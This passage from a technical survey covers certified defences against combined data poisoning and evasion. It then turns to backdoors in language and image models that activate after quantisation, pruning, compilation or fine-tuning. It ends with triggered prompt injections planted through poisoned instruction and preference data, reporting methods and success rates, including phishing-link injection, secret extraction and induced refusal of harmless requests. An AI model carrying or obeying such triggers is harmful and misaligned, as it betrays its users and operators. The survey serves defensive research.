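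The best weight is $1/x$, which lies between 0.91 and 1.11 depending on what the attacker did. After the third update, FullCert's interval contains all of these values. The gradient can then have either sign, since weights that are too low should rise and weights that are too high should fall. Interval arithmetic doesn't track which gradient belongs to which weight, so it raises the upper end by 0.23 and lowers the lower end by 0.13. The wider interval then produces an even wider range of gradients at the next update. Lorenz and colleagues sketch a proof, for a simplified setting with a single optimum, that training on intervals starts to diverge once the interval contains the optimum.

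This can make the model lose its certificates. Suppose the model answers "yes" when $wx$ is above 0.5, the test input is 1, and the attacker may also change that input by up to 0.1. After two updates, the lowest value in FullCert's interval is $0.628 \times 0.9 \approx 0.57$, so FullCert certifies the "yes". After four updates, the lowest value in the interval is 0.47, so FullCert can no longer certify it, even though the lowest value an attacker could actually cause has risen from 0.65 to 0.80.

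Shorter training therefore helps. Lorenz and colleagues also recommend small steps, so that the interval doesn't include the optimum too early, but their experiments don't clearly support this. On a simple dataset, certified accuracy was 71% with a learning rate of 0.01 and 75% with a rate of 1.0. They suggest that the larger steps did better because training needed fewer of them.

### How much FullCert can certify

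The simple dataset is Two-Moons, in which each input is a point on a plane and the two classes form interlocking crescents. FullCert certified about 75% of test points as correct for a three-layer network trained from scratch, with a radius of 0.001 for both the training data and the test input. It certified 60% on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with a radius of 0.0001.

Both tasks have two classes, so a model that always answered "1" would be right about half the time. Its certified accuracy would also be about 50% at any radius, because nobody can change its answer. The MNIST result is only about 10 points better. The radius is also tiny, at about a fortieth of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The customary evasion budget for small photographs is 8 levels, about 300 times as large.

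A two-layer network did better on Two-Moons, averaging 82% over ten runs at radius 0.001. At 0.01 the average was 72%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, because training diverged from some starting weights. At 0.1 the average was 37%. This is worse than guessing because predictions without a certificate count as failures.

Lorenz and colleagues could certify more predictions when they first trained the model on 100 clean examples, because a model that starts close to the optimum needs fewer training steps after that. But the developer needs 100 examples that nobody could have tampered with, and once those examples alone have brought the model near its best accuracy, training on the rest of the data adds almost nothing.

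The certified radii are so small because the intervals are loose. Computing time is a lesser obstacle, since a hundred passes through the Two-Moons dataset took 7.6 seconds with intervals and half a second without them.

### Tighter intervals

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces interval arithmetic with exact optimisation. It expresses the forward pass, the gradient and the update as a set of equations, and uses an optimiser to find the smallest and largest value each new weight could take. This preserves the connection between a weight and its gradient, so the intervals can shrink. In the one-weight example, the second update would give 0.72 to 0.78 instead of 0.63 to 0.88.

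The range MIBP-Cert computes is still slightly wider than the true range, because between updates it keeps only the two ends of each interval and discards the information about which training data led to which weight. Encoding all of training in one optimization problem would avoid this, but the problem would take far too long to solve.

On Two-Moons at a radius of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 81.4% of test points, compared with 71.5% for FullCert. At smaller radii the two were about equal. The comparison may favor MIBP-Cert because it leaves the test input unaltered, while the FullCert figure comes from the earlier paper, whose definition of certified accuracy also lets the attacker move the test point. But a third method, which Lorenz and colleagues retrained under matching conditions, reached only 69.0%, so MIBP-Cert's tighter bounds probably account for much of the difference.

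This method is slow because it solves two optimisation problems for every weight at every step. On a network with only 102 weights, one pass through 100 training points took 19 seconds on average, compared with about a hundredth of a second for FullCert. In a separate timing test, going from 102 weights to 152 made a pass nearly six times slower.

MIBP-Cert can also handle limits that an interval can't express, such as a missing survey answer that could be any of the valid options. On a health survey of 714 older adults, 96% of test predictions would have stayed the same whatever the missing answers in the training data had been. This check is also useful when nobody has tampered with the data, although the model was right only slightly more than half the time.

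The third method in that comparison, by Sosnin and colleagues (2024), assumes the attacker can alter at most $n$ examples in each batch. For each weight, it calculates how far each example in a batch could shift the gradient, then adds up the $n$ largest shifts. This is still pessimistic, because the $n$ worst examples for one weight are seldom the worst for another. Because the limit applies to each batch and not to the whole dataset, certificates are stronger when the batches are large. To cover examples the attacker has invented, the developer has to clip the gradients, which caps the influence of any one example.

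Most of their experiments fix the test input, including one in which a network learns steering angles from video with poisoned labels. But their certificate against backdoors also lets the test input vary, which makes it a true joint certificate. They tested it on a task that separates retinal scans of normal eyes from those of diseased ones. They trained a small convolutional network on trusted data, then retrained its dense layer on a mix that included possibly poisoned scans of one disease. Even with no poisoning, allowing the test input to change by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%. Most of the weakness in that test therefore came from inference, and a tighter evasion certifier might help.

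In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues extended the framework with mixed-integer bounds broadly similar to MIBP-Cert's, and applied it to privacy and to removing a person's data from a model. In 2026, some of the same researchers published the exact poisoning certificates mentioned in the section on threat models.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) certify ordinary and graph networks against poisoning and backdoors without following the training steps. They treat a network as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose trained state has an exact mathematical description. According to Sosnin and colleagues (2024), this equivalence makes the guarantee certain only for infinitely wide networks, and the method handles fewer kinds of attack than their own. Even so, it suits graphs, where the combined attacks of Erdogan and colleagues did so much damage.

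### Voting

The second family of proofs doesn't require analyzing the training process. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of $n$ groups, trains one model on each group, and predicts the class with the most votes. A poisoned example can only affect the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning class leads by enough votes, a few poisoned examples can't change the prediction.

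This covers poisoning alone, because a change to the test input could affect every model at once. PECAN fills the gap by running an evasion certifier on each model. Models whose answers the attacker might be able to change by altering the input count as abstaining. Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the winning class, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up, and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. Ignoring ties, the prediction is safe against the insertion or deletion of up to

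$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples, together with any allowed change to the input. In the worst case the attacker controls all $N_3$ abstaining models and also moves $r$ votes from the winner to the runner-up. The winner still leads as long as $N_1 - r > N_2 + N_3 + r$.

Suppose 100 models classify an image of a digit, with 70 certified votes for "7", 10 for "1" and 20 abstentions. Then $r = 20$. Altering a training example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the answer stays the same even if the attacker alters any ten training examples and also changes the image.

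The formula also means that $r$ can't exceed $n/2$, which corresponds to $n/4$ altered examples, even if all $n$ models agree. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used up to 3,000 groups, which could withstand at most 750 altered images, or 1.25% of the training set. But with that many groups, each model learns from about 20 images. On a collection of 600,000 malicious and harmless programs, 400 groups could withstand at most 100 altered examples, or 0.017%. An attacker who spent $1,000 on expired domains could have controlled a slightly larger share of the image datasets Carlini and colleagues studied.

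Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against real backdoors. A patch attack on images succeeded 90.24% of the time on average without PECAN and 0.67% with it. In an attack on malware detectors, the attacker gives some harmless training programs unusual feature values, so that the detector learns to classify programs with those values as harmless, and then gives malware the same values. PECAN reduced this attack's success rate from 66.37% to 2.19%. The rates with PECAN count only wrong answers that it certified, so inputs on which it abstains, giving no guarantee, never count as successes for the attacker. A low rate is therefore useful only if PECAN doesn't abstain too often. Poisoning might make it abstain more, as in the attacks on certifiers described earlier.

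### Voting with noise

The other voting methods extend randomised smoothing from the test input to the training set. The defender trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data, adds noise to the test input too, and takes the most common answer. RAB (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for changes of bounded $\ell_2$ norm.

BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, a year before PECAN, also trains each model on a small part of the data. It draws each sample at random and randomly changes some of the pixel values or labels. If an attacker has poisoned 1% of the data and each sample holds 100 examples, about 37% of the samples contain no poisoned examples. In the rest, the random changes make poisoned and clean examples harder to tell apart. The proof then bounds how far the vote could shift under the worst model behavior consistent with the votes observed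 on the given data.

| Method | Attacker's changes in training | Attacker's changes at inference | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | A limited number of examples, each within an $\ell_2$ limit | Within an $\ell_2$ limit | Probabilistic | About the same training as BagFlip |
| BagFlip | A limited number of examples, each in a few features or the label | A few features | Probabilistic | 1,000 models; about 16 hours on one graphics processor for MNIST |
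| PECAN | A limited number of insertions and deletions, of any kind | Whatever the evasion certifier covers | Certain | One model per group; certificates in seconds |

BagFlip's guarantee is probabilistic because the defender estimates the vote from 1,000 models, at a confidence level of 99.9%. That confidence level holds for only a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train new models, whereas PECAN's models can make any number of predictions. BagFlip also needs a lookup table, which took two hours to prepare for MNIST.

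On MNIST images of 0 and 1, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images as correct when the attacker could change one pixel in 1.5% of the training images and one pixel in the test image. RAB certified none at that level of poisoning and 74.4% with no poisoning, but its certificates had to cover far more attacks. RAB's limit was a change of $\ell_2$ length 1, which allows turning one pixel from black to white but also allows moving all 784 pixels by 9 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues treat the two methods' limits as equivalent here because the one-pixel change has length 1.

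BagFlip did much worse on photographs. It certified 34.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and birds when the attacker could alter 0.1% of the training set, less than a model that always answers "airplane" would get right. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it certified almost nothing, because the models couldn't learn from such noisy pictures. PECAN adds no noise to the training data, and it certified more predictions than BagFlip on CIFAR-10, MNIST and the malware data, with similar ordinary accuracy.

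All three papers call the attacks backdoors, but their guarantees are full joint certificates because they also cover a perturbation that the attacker computes after seeing the trained models.

### Few large changes or many small ones

FullCert and BagFlip have each certified 60% of test images of the digits 1 and 7, but against very different attackers. FullCert's attacker could move every pixel of every image by 0.0001. BagFlip's attacker could change either one pixel or the label in 0.5% of the training images, as well as one pixel in the test image, and could change those pixels by any amount.

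Neither guarantee covers the other's attacker. Changing a pixel from black to white is a change of 1, or 10,000 times FullCert's radius. FullCert's intervals cannot express "only one pixel", so it could include this change only by letting every pixel of every image take any value from 0 to 1, and nothing could be learned from such data. Under BagFlip, a change of 0.0001 to every pixel counts as 784 altered pixels in every training image. The same change also defeats PECAN's proof, because every group would contain altered examples and none of the votes would be safe.

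When Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip, each worked against the kind of attacker it was designed for but not against the other's. They argue that a model should ideally resist both. Using FullCert in place of PECAN's evasion certifier might achieve this. A model's vote would then count only if small changes to all of its training data and to the test input couldn't alter it. The winning class's lead in votes would protect against large changes to a few examples. The logic of PECAN's proof would still hold. But each model would have very little training data, and FullCert's intervals are already too loose with plenty of it.

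Some attacks lie outside both kinds of limit. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that certificates don't help against triggers that are natural features of a scene or physical objects. A pair of sunglasses, for example, changes many pixels by a large amount. Raising the limits wouldn't solve this, because some small changes should alter the prediction. In the paper's example, adding a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1 turns it into a 7.

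### The scale that proofs have reached

The certificates that work with the largest models leave most of the training out of the proof. In 2025, Lai and colleagues introduced LeFCert, a method for certifying classifiers built on CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. The user supplies a few labelled pictures for each class. LeFCert measures the distance from a new picture to each of these in CLIP's internal representation, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It combines this average with the new picture's distance to the name of the class, which the attacker can't alter. This limits how far a few poisoned pictures can shift the result, and LeFCert calculates that limit.

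With three poisoned examples, LeFCert certified 92% of test pictures from Tiered-ImageNet, a photo dataset for this kind of task, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. It checks five pictures in less than a second. But the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with CLIP or the test picture, so it covers only poisoning of the user's own examples.

| Method | Covers altered test inputs | Scale of the tests |
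|---|---|---|
| FullCert | Yes | Three-layer network, two digits |
| RAB | Yes | Up to ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet |
| BagFlip | Yes | MNIST; almost no guarantee on CIFAR-10 |
| PECAN | Yes | CIFAR-10; 600,000 programs |
| Sosnin and colleagues (2024) | Only in the backdoor version | Dense layer of a small image network |
| Gosch and colleagues | Yes, for backdoors | Certain only for infinitely wide networks |
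| MIBP-Cert | No | Small networks trained on fewer than 600 examples |
| LeFCert | No | CLIP, with its own training left out |

PECAN looks like the most practical choice for a developer who wants a joint guarantee today. It works with large datasets, its certificates hold with certainty, and it will benefit from any improvement in evasion certifiers. Its drawback is lower accuracy, because each of its models sees only a small part of the data. FullCert has the advantage of certifying a single, ordinary model, but so far only for tiny models and tiny changes.

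MIBP-Cert could probably be extended into a joint method without much new theory, though speed is a harder problem. It already passes the test input through the optimiser at the end, so letting that input vary would add only a few constraints.

All of these proofs start from the data and assume that the developer trains the model as planned. They don't cover a dishonest contractor or anyone who changes the weights after training.

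## Changes to a model between training and use

A model's weights often change after training, even without an attack. The owner may compress the model to fit on a phone, fine-tune it for a new task, or let it keep learning from the inputs it receives. Each of these steps produces a different model from the one that was tested. A threat model that covers only training and inference omits these steps.

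The formula for joint risk can include changes made between training and use by replacing $f_{\theta(S')}$, the model the attacker faces at inference, with $f_{C(\theta(S'))}$, where $C$ is whatever the owner does to the weights before use. The attacker can often guess $C$, because most owners use the same few tools. A robustness score or certificate for $\theta$ doesn't automatically hold for $C(\theta)$.

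### Rounding the weights

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A 32-bit weight may be reduced to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. Common methods divide the weights into blocks, scale each block by its largest weight, and round every weight to the nearest allowed value.

Rounding a model's weights can reverse its decision. Suppose a classifier adds up three weights and outputs "safe" if the total is positive. With weights of 0.14, −0.06 and −0.06, the total is 0.02 and the output is "safe". Rounded to the nearest tenth, the weights become 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the total is −0.1, and the output is "unsafe".

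Any model whose first weight is between 0.05 and 0.15 and whose other two are between −0.15 and −0.05 rounds to the same three numbers, and so has the same compressed version. Some of these models output "safe" and others "unsafe". Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, that models with the same compressed version can behave differently. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once somebody rounds its weights.

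*Qu-ANTI-zation* (Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can train an image classifier to fail when it is quantized. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks was 93.2% accurate at full precision but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which is the level of guessing. A network trained without the attack lost no accuracy at 8 bits.

Compressing a network can activate a backdoor planted in its weights. The attack has three stages: the attacker alters the weights, the owner compresses them, and the attacker then adds a trigger to the input. In one network, the trigger was a white square. At full precision, 11.3% of images with the square were assigned to the attacker's class, about the share that belonged there. At 8 bits, 99.2% were, while accuracy on clean images was still 91.4%. In another network, the backdoor succeeded only 31% of the time at 8 bits but 96% at 4 bits.

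### Language models that misbehave once compressed

Many people run language models on their own computers, and usually have to compress them first. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, attacked models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through three simple rounding methods that users often apply themselves. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to nine formats of GGUF, a family of file types with more than 100 million downloads. GGUF sets its scaling to minimise rounding error, so the attacker can't calculate exactly which weights will round to the same model, but an estimate was good enough for the attack to work.

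These attacks need no trigger in the input. The table shows the percentage of the time each model behaved as described. The first four rows are for an 8-bit method, and the last three are for a 4-bit GGUF format.

| Model and behaviour | Original | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, writes secure code | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 |
| Phi-2, writes secure code | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 |
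| Gemma-2b, refuses harmless requests | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-2b, mentions McDonald's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, writes secure code | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refuses harmless requests | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mentions McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 |

At full precision, the attacked models in the table wrote more secure code than the originals, so a customer who compared security scores might prefer them. The code tests covered only the few kinds of vulnerability the attack targeted.

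Newer attacks are stronger. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 86% for refusals, 92% for advertisements and 98% for jailbreaks, in which the model complies with harmful requests. Dardini and colleagues attacked models that translate military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests, the repaired models never confused friend and enemy at 16 bits, but they did so in up to 85% of cases after compression. The messages were synthetic, and their regular wording may have made the attack easier. How well an attack carried over from one compression method to another depended on the method and the model, and the number of bits alone didn't predict it.

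### Defences against attacks on compression

The simplest defence adds a little random noise to the weights before rounding. The noise probably pushes enough weights into a neighbouring rounding interval to disrupt the attack. On Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the compressed model's share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its score on a coding benchmark rose slightly. A tenth of that noise raised the share only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's coding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right level was 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues found these levels by measuring how well the attack still worked, so a user who doesn't know the attack can't find them the same way.

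Noise also fails against some attacks. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, noise as large as the rounding errors left the image backdoor about 99% effective. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested defences against an attack that plants a few very large weights, which stretch the scale so that other weights round to zero. Compressed language models misbehaved 68% of the time with no defence and 59% with noise.

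The defence proposed by Seo and colleagues reduced the misbehaviour rate to 0.3%. It feeds the same inputs to the full-precision and compressed versions of each layer, finds the directions in which the outputs differ, and stores a correction for them. Preparing the correction requires 50 ordinary prompts and no knowledge of the attack. The average compressed model grew from 2.8 to 4.9 gibibytes, which used up about 30% of the memory that compression had saved. A smaller correction added only 0.1 gibibytes but left a misbehaviour rate of 7%. The method relies on the full-precision model being harmless, and no attacker has yet tried to hide the differences between the two versions.

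Testing the compressed file would have exposed all the language-model attacks in the table, provided the tester looked for the right behaviour. This can take only a few requests. If a model refuses 22% of harmless requests, twenty requests will produce at least one refusal more than 99% of the time. Most of the work is in repeating the test for each format, since a publisher who offers nine formats has nine models to test. An image backdoor is harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger. The tester would have to run a backdoor detector on the rounded weights, and Hong and colleagues point out that most detectors were designed for full-precision models.

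Other preparation steps cause the same problem. Pruning, for example, shrinks a model by setting its less important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built language models that turned malicious when pruned with any of the three methods in vLLM, a popular program for running such models. In the most successful case, the pruned model inserted the attacker's chosen content in 99.5% of its answers.

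Even a compiler, which translates a model into fast code for particular hardware, changes the arithmetic slightly. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes experiments on six models and three compilers in which backdoors were dormant before compilation and worked every time afterwards. It also reports natural triggers, which exploit these small differences, in 31 of 100 real-world models. Tests therefore need to use the compiled program.

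### Backdoors and fine-tuning

Unlike compression, which usually aims to preserve a model's behaviour, fine-tuning is meant to change it. A backdoor can still survive fine-tuning, as the traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues partly did after retraining on Swedish signs. Later experiments suggest that survival depends on where the backdoor is and how much of the model the customer retrains.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compares three backdoors in a classifier of German traffic signs that a customer fine-tunes on Belgian ones. The first, which the attacker wrote directly into the weights, disappeared after a single pass through the data. The second, a BadNets backdoor learned from poisoned images, faded slowly. The third, built into the network's structure, remained because fine-tuning changes only the weights, not the structure. *Context is the Key* (2024) reports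 that fine-tuning weakened backdoors in vision transformers more when the customer used all the available data than when they used 1% or 10% of it.

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than fine-tuning the whole network, but it leaves most of the attack's effect in place. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole network removed their compression attacks. When they instead took compromised networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and retrained only the last layer for CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 74% at full precision and 20–24% after compression. With an uncompromised starting network, accuracy stayed at 71% even at 4 bits.

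Fine-tuning can also activate an attack. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues prepared small language models that behaved normally until a customer fine-tuned them on harmless data. One Llama model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 94.7% afterwards. Fine-tuning also makes unattacked models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the increase was smaller for the ordinary version of this model, from 4.4% to 24.2%. The attack's success depends on the customer's data. An attacked Phi-2 inserted an advertisement in 65.3% of its answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions.

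*Poison-then-Hide* does the same to image models, with a trigger. After the customer fine-tuned every layer on clean satellite pictures, the classifier was 93% accurate, but it labeled 87% of images with the trigger as "parking lot". Four older attacks of this kind succeeded on between 2% and 22% of images. Before fine-tuning, the trigger almost never worked, but the released network also classified satellite pictures no better than guessing, so testing the trigger at that stage revealed little.

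The attacker must anticipate the customer's task. The backdoor carried over to a different collection of satellite pictures, but when the attacker prepared a model for photographs of house numbers and the customer fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of answers.

In the fine-tuned satellite model, removing neurons that clean images seldom activate cut the trigger's success to 20%, but also cut accuracy to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the trigger's success to 48%. A detector made for CLIP found the backdoor in all five CLIP models tested, and its repair reduced the trigger's success to about 2%.

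A customer can catch the language-model attack by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning. Because untampered models also do worse on these tests after fine-tuning, the customer needs a comparison, such as a trusted model fine-tuned on the same data, which roughly doubles the training cost. The image attack is harder to catch. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models and identified the wrong classes. Outside CLIP, no cheap test would reliably have found the attack.

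### Whether resistance to evasion survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also destroy robustness that a model gained in earlier training. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) took vision transformers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on new sets of photographs, some copies normally and others on adversarial examples. They then attacked both with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

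On Caltech256, a dataset of images of everyday objects, normal fine-tuning of a whole network preserved only about 1% of the robust accuracy that adversarial fine-tuning achieved. Retraining only the last layer preserved about 87%, because it left the robust features unchanged. On CIFAR-10 this advantage largely disappeared, and retraining only the last layer gave lower clean accuracy, probably because the existing features suited its images less well.

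A customer who retrains only the last layer preserves the model's robustness but can also preserve an attack. Retraining every layer removes many backdoors, along with most of the robustness. These two findings come from different models, so an experiment that measured both in one model would be more convincing.

Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network may be the best compromise, since Niu and colleagues found that it also erased ordinary backdoors. Hua and colleagues used seven PGD steps for each training step, which makes training take roughly eight times as much computation. They also found that adversarially training the last layer first, and then the whole network, raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.4, averaged over five datasets and several fine-tuning methods.

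The starting model also matters. When that model had no adversarial training, adversarially retraining the last layer gave less than 5% robust accuracy, and CLIP's much larger training set didn't help. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that ordinary pretraining made fine-tuned models more sensitive to perturbations, and that retraining every layer reduced this effect. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of training for robustness and found that convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. It averaged over more kinds of perturbation and more architectures, which may explain the disagreement.

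Rerunning PGD on the fine-tuned model would reveal any loss of robustness. This requires one evasion test per fine-tuned model, which takes far less compute than adversarial fine-tuning.

### Models that learn from live inputs

Some models keep changing while they are in use. The owner of a spam filter may retrain it every week on recent mail. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's weights on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, for example to help a camera system cope with fog. In both cases, an input that evades the model also becomes training data, so the same input can both evade and poison the model.

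Let $\theta_t$ be the weights when input $t$ arrives, and let $U$ be the update rule. The attacker submits $x'_t$, the model answers, and the weights become

$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, x'_t)$$

Some models keep learning from the inputs they receive in use, and some of these update on an input before answering it. An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible has to plan the whole sequence of inputs, because the input most likely to fool the model now may not be the one that most damages later answers. Separate budgets for training and inference no longer make sense, because each altered input counts against both.

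In the earlier threshold classifier example, ten training examples with value 4, labelled class 0, moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. If the owner instead retrains after every input, using the classifier's own answers as labels, the classifier assigns a 4 to class 1, which raises that class's mean and therefore the threshold. If no other inputs arrive, 14 of these are enough to reach 0.7. The classifier labels them correctly if they really belong to class 1, so an attacker who also wants to cause errors along the way can submit class-1 inputs just below the threshold. The classifier wrongly assigns each one to class 0, which raises that class's mean and therefore the threshold, so the next input can be slightly higher. Reaching 0.7 this way takes about 160 inputs, each of which is also a successful evasion. After either attack, the classifier misclassifies the test point at 0.6 without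 any perturbation.

Benign inputs would slow the drift in both cases. Real systems may also be harder to attack than early experiments suggested. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier work gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as full access to the weights or to other users' inputs. They designed an attack that doesn't need other users' inputs, and in their benchmark adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed. Poisoned inputs can still lower accuracy on other users' inputs.

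In federated learning, too, the model keeps changing. Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants. Five were malicious but behaved honestly for the first 2,000 rounds, then planted a backdoor that compression activates over the next 350. The backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit model rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, it stayed below 20%, and accuracy was above 78%. A server that tested only at the start, or only at full precision, would have missed the backdoor.

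A test before release can't catch damage that later inputs cause. The owner has to repeat the clean and evasion tests as the model changes, using a fixed set of trusted, labelled inputs. Testing after every update takes a lot of computation. If a model adapts after every 200 inputs with one gradient calculation each, a 20-step PGD test on 1,000 images takes 100 times as much computation as the update. An owner could test less often and keep the last weights that passed, to restore if a test fails, but between tests users would get answers from a model that nobody has checked. Holding back each update until it passes would prevent this, but the model would adapt more slowly to the fog.

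## Language models: poisoned training data combined with hostile prompts

The joint threat models described so far also apply to language models, but the training stages and the attacks have different names. Users of a chatbot can sometimes poison it and attack it through the same text box, because developers may train the next version on users' ratings of its answers.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, it learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. An attacker may be able to poison the data at any of these stages.

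The two main attacks at inference are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model processes for someone other than the attacker. For example, a seller could hide an instruction in a product review so that a model's summary of the reviews includes advice not to buy a rival's product.

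Both are evasion attacks, but they have no natural equivalent of a limit of 8 brightness levels. The limit is usually on which part of the input the attacker controls. Let $s_i$ be a user's instruction, $d_i$ the material the model reads, and $E$ all the text that an attacker could add to that material. The joint risk for prompt injection is then

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \max_{S' \in \mathcal{T}(S)} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \; \max_{e \in E}\; \Pr\big[f_{\theta(S')}(s_i,\, d_i + e)\ \text{carries out}\ e\big]$$

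The formula uses a probability because a language model's output is partly random. In a jailbreak, the attacker also writes the request $s_i$.

### Prompt injection with a planted trigger

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, tested an attacker who acts during both training and use. The attacker can add a few examples to the instruction-tuning data, perhaps by publishing a dataset or working as a paid annotator, but can't tamper with the training code or the running model. These examples train the model to follow any instruction marked with a trigger and ignore the user's. Later, the attacker puts a marked instruction on a web page for the model to read.

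As in AdvTrojan, the trigger has no fixed effect of its own, and the attacker decides at inference what the model should do. Chen and colleagues poisoned 2% of 100,000 training examples for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tried four tasks:

- Phishing: the model should give the user a phishing link.
- Advertising: the model should write an advertisement.
- General injection: the model should answer an unrelated question.
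- Prompt extraction: the model should reveal a password that its operator has told it to keep secret.

They tested five defences. Three add text to the prompt to keep the model on its original task. The other two, StruQ and SecAlign, are forms of adversarial training. StruQ fine-tunes the model to answer the user's request when the input contains injected instructions. SecAlign also shows the model the answer it should avoid. The table gives the success rate on the phishing task, in per cent. The ordinary injection combines several standard tricks.

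| Model | Ordinary, no defence | Ordinary, StruQ | Ordinary, SecAlign | Triggered, StruQ | Triggered, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 25.2 | 0 | 100 | 97.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.6 | 7.0 | 0 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 100 | 39.4 | 0 | 100 | 98.2 |

SecAlign stopped all the ordinary injections in the table but almost none of the triggered ones. This is probably because its training examples contained no triggers, so the model learned to ignore instructions without a trigger but kept following those with one. The three defences that only add text to the prompt stopped none of the triggered phishing attacks.

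The triggered attack also succeeded at least 90% of the time on general injection. On advertising, only SecAlign on Mistral substantially weakened the attack, halving its success rate. Prompt extraction was harder, with success rates of 59% to 89% against the two adversarial training methods. Poisoning added little on Mistral with SecAlign, where the triggered attack extracted the password 63% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for ordinary injections.

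The attack's success depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. In a further test on Qwen2 with the phishing task, poisoning 0.5% of the examples worked about as well as poisoning 2%. The attack was already weaker at 0.1% (100 examples), although Chen and colleagues write that it weakens below that level. At 0.1%, it succeeded about 70% of the time with no defence and about 7% with StruQ. Removing most of the poison may therefore still help a developer a lot, because adversarial training can counter a weak backdoor.

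Removing the poison is difficult. One common filter discards training examples with high perplexity, which are those a language model finds hard to predict. The poisoned examples had lower perplexity than the clean ones on average, so the filter would have thrown out the wrong data. Chen and colleagues also tried blending the poisoned model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model and fine-tuning the result. On the advertising task, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on Qwen2 and Mistral, and 50% of the time on Llama3. The poison lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than 0.5%, so an ordinary capability test wouldn't have raised suspicion.

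### Weakening a model without a trigger

Poisoned training data can also make a language model more vulnerable to ordinary prompt injections, much as Mehra and colleagues' poison shrank the margins of image classifiers. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) added 100 poisoned comparisons to 1,000 clean ones used for preference training. The poisoned comparisons favoured answers that followed an injected instruction.

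Each model received a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of injections that made it do the attacker's task instead of the user's. Averaged over 49 pairs of tasks, the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.39 after clean training to 0.66 after poisoned training, and the score for Gemma 7B rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The increase was smaller for Llama 2 7B (0.27 to 0.39) and Falcon 7B (0.40 to 0.51). The models' scores on three standard capability tests changed by less than 3 percentage points.

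A test with ordinary injections would measure this damage directly, since the attacker needs no secret trigger. But the tester needs a clean model for comparison, because a high score alone isn't evidence of poisoning. Falcon scored 0.40 after clean training, slightly worse than the poisoned Llama 2.

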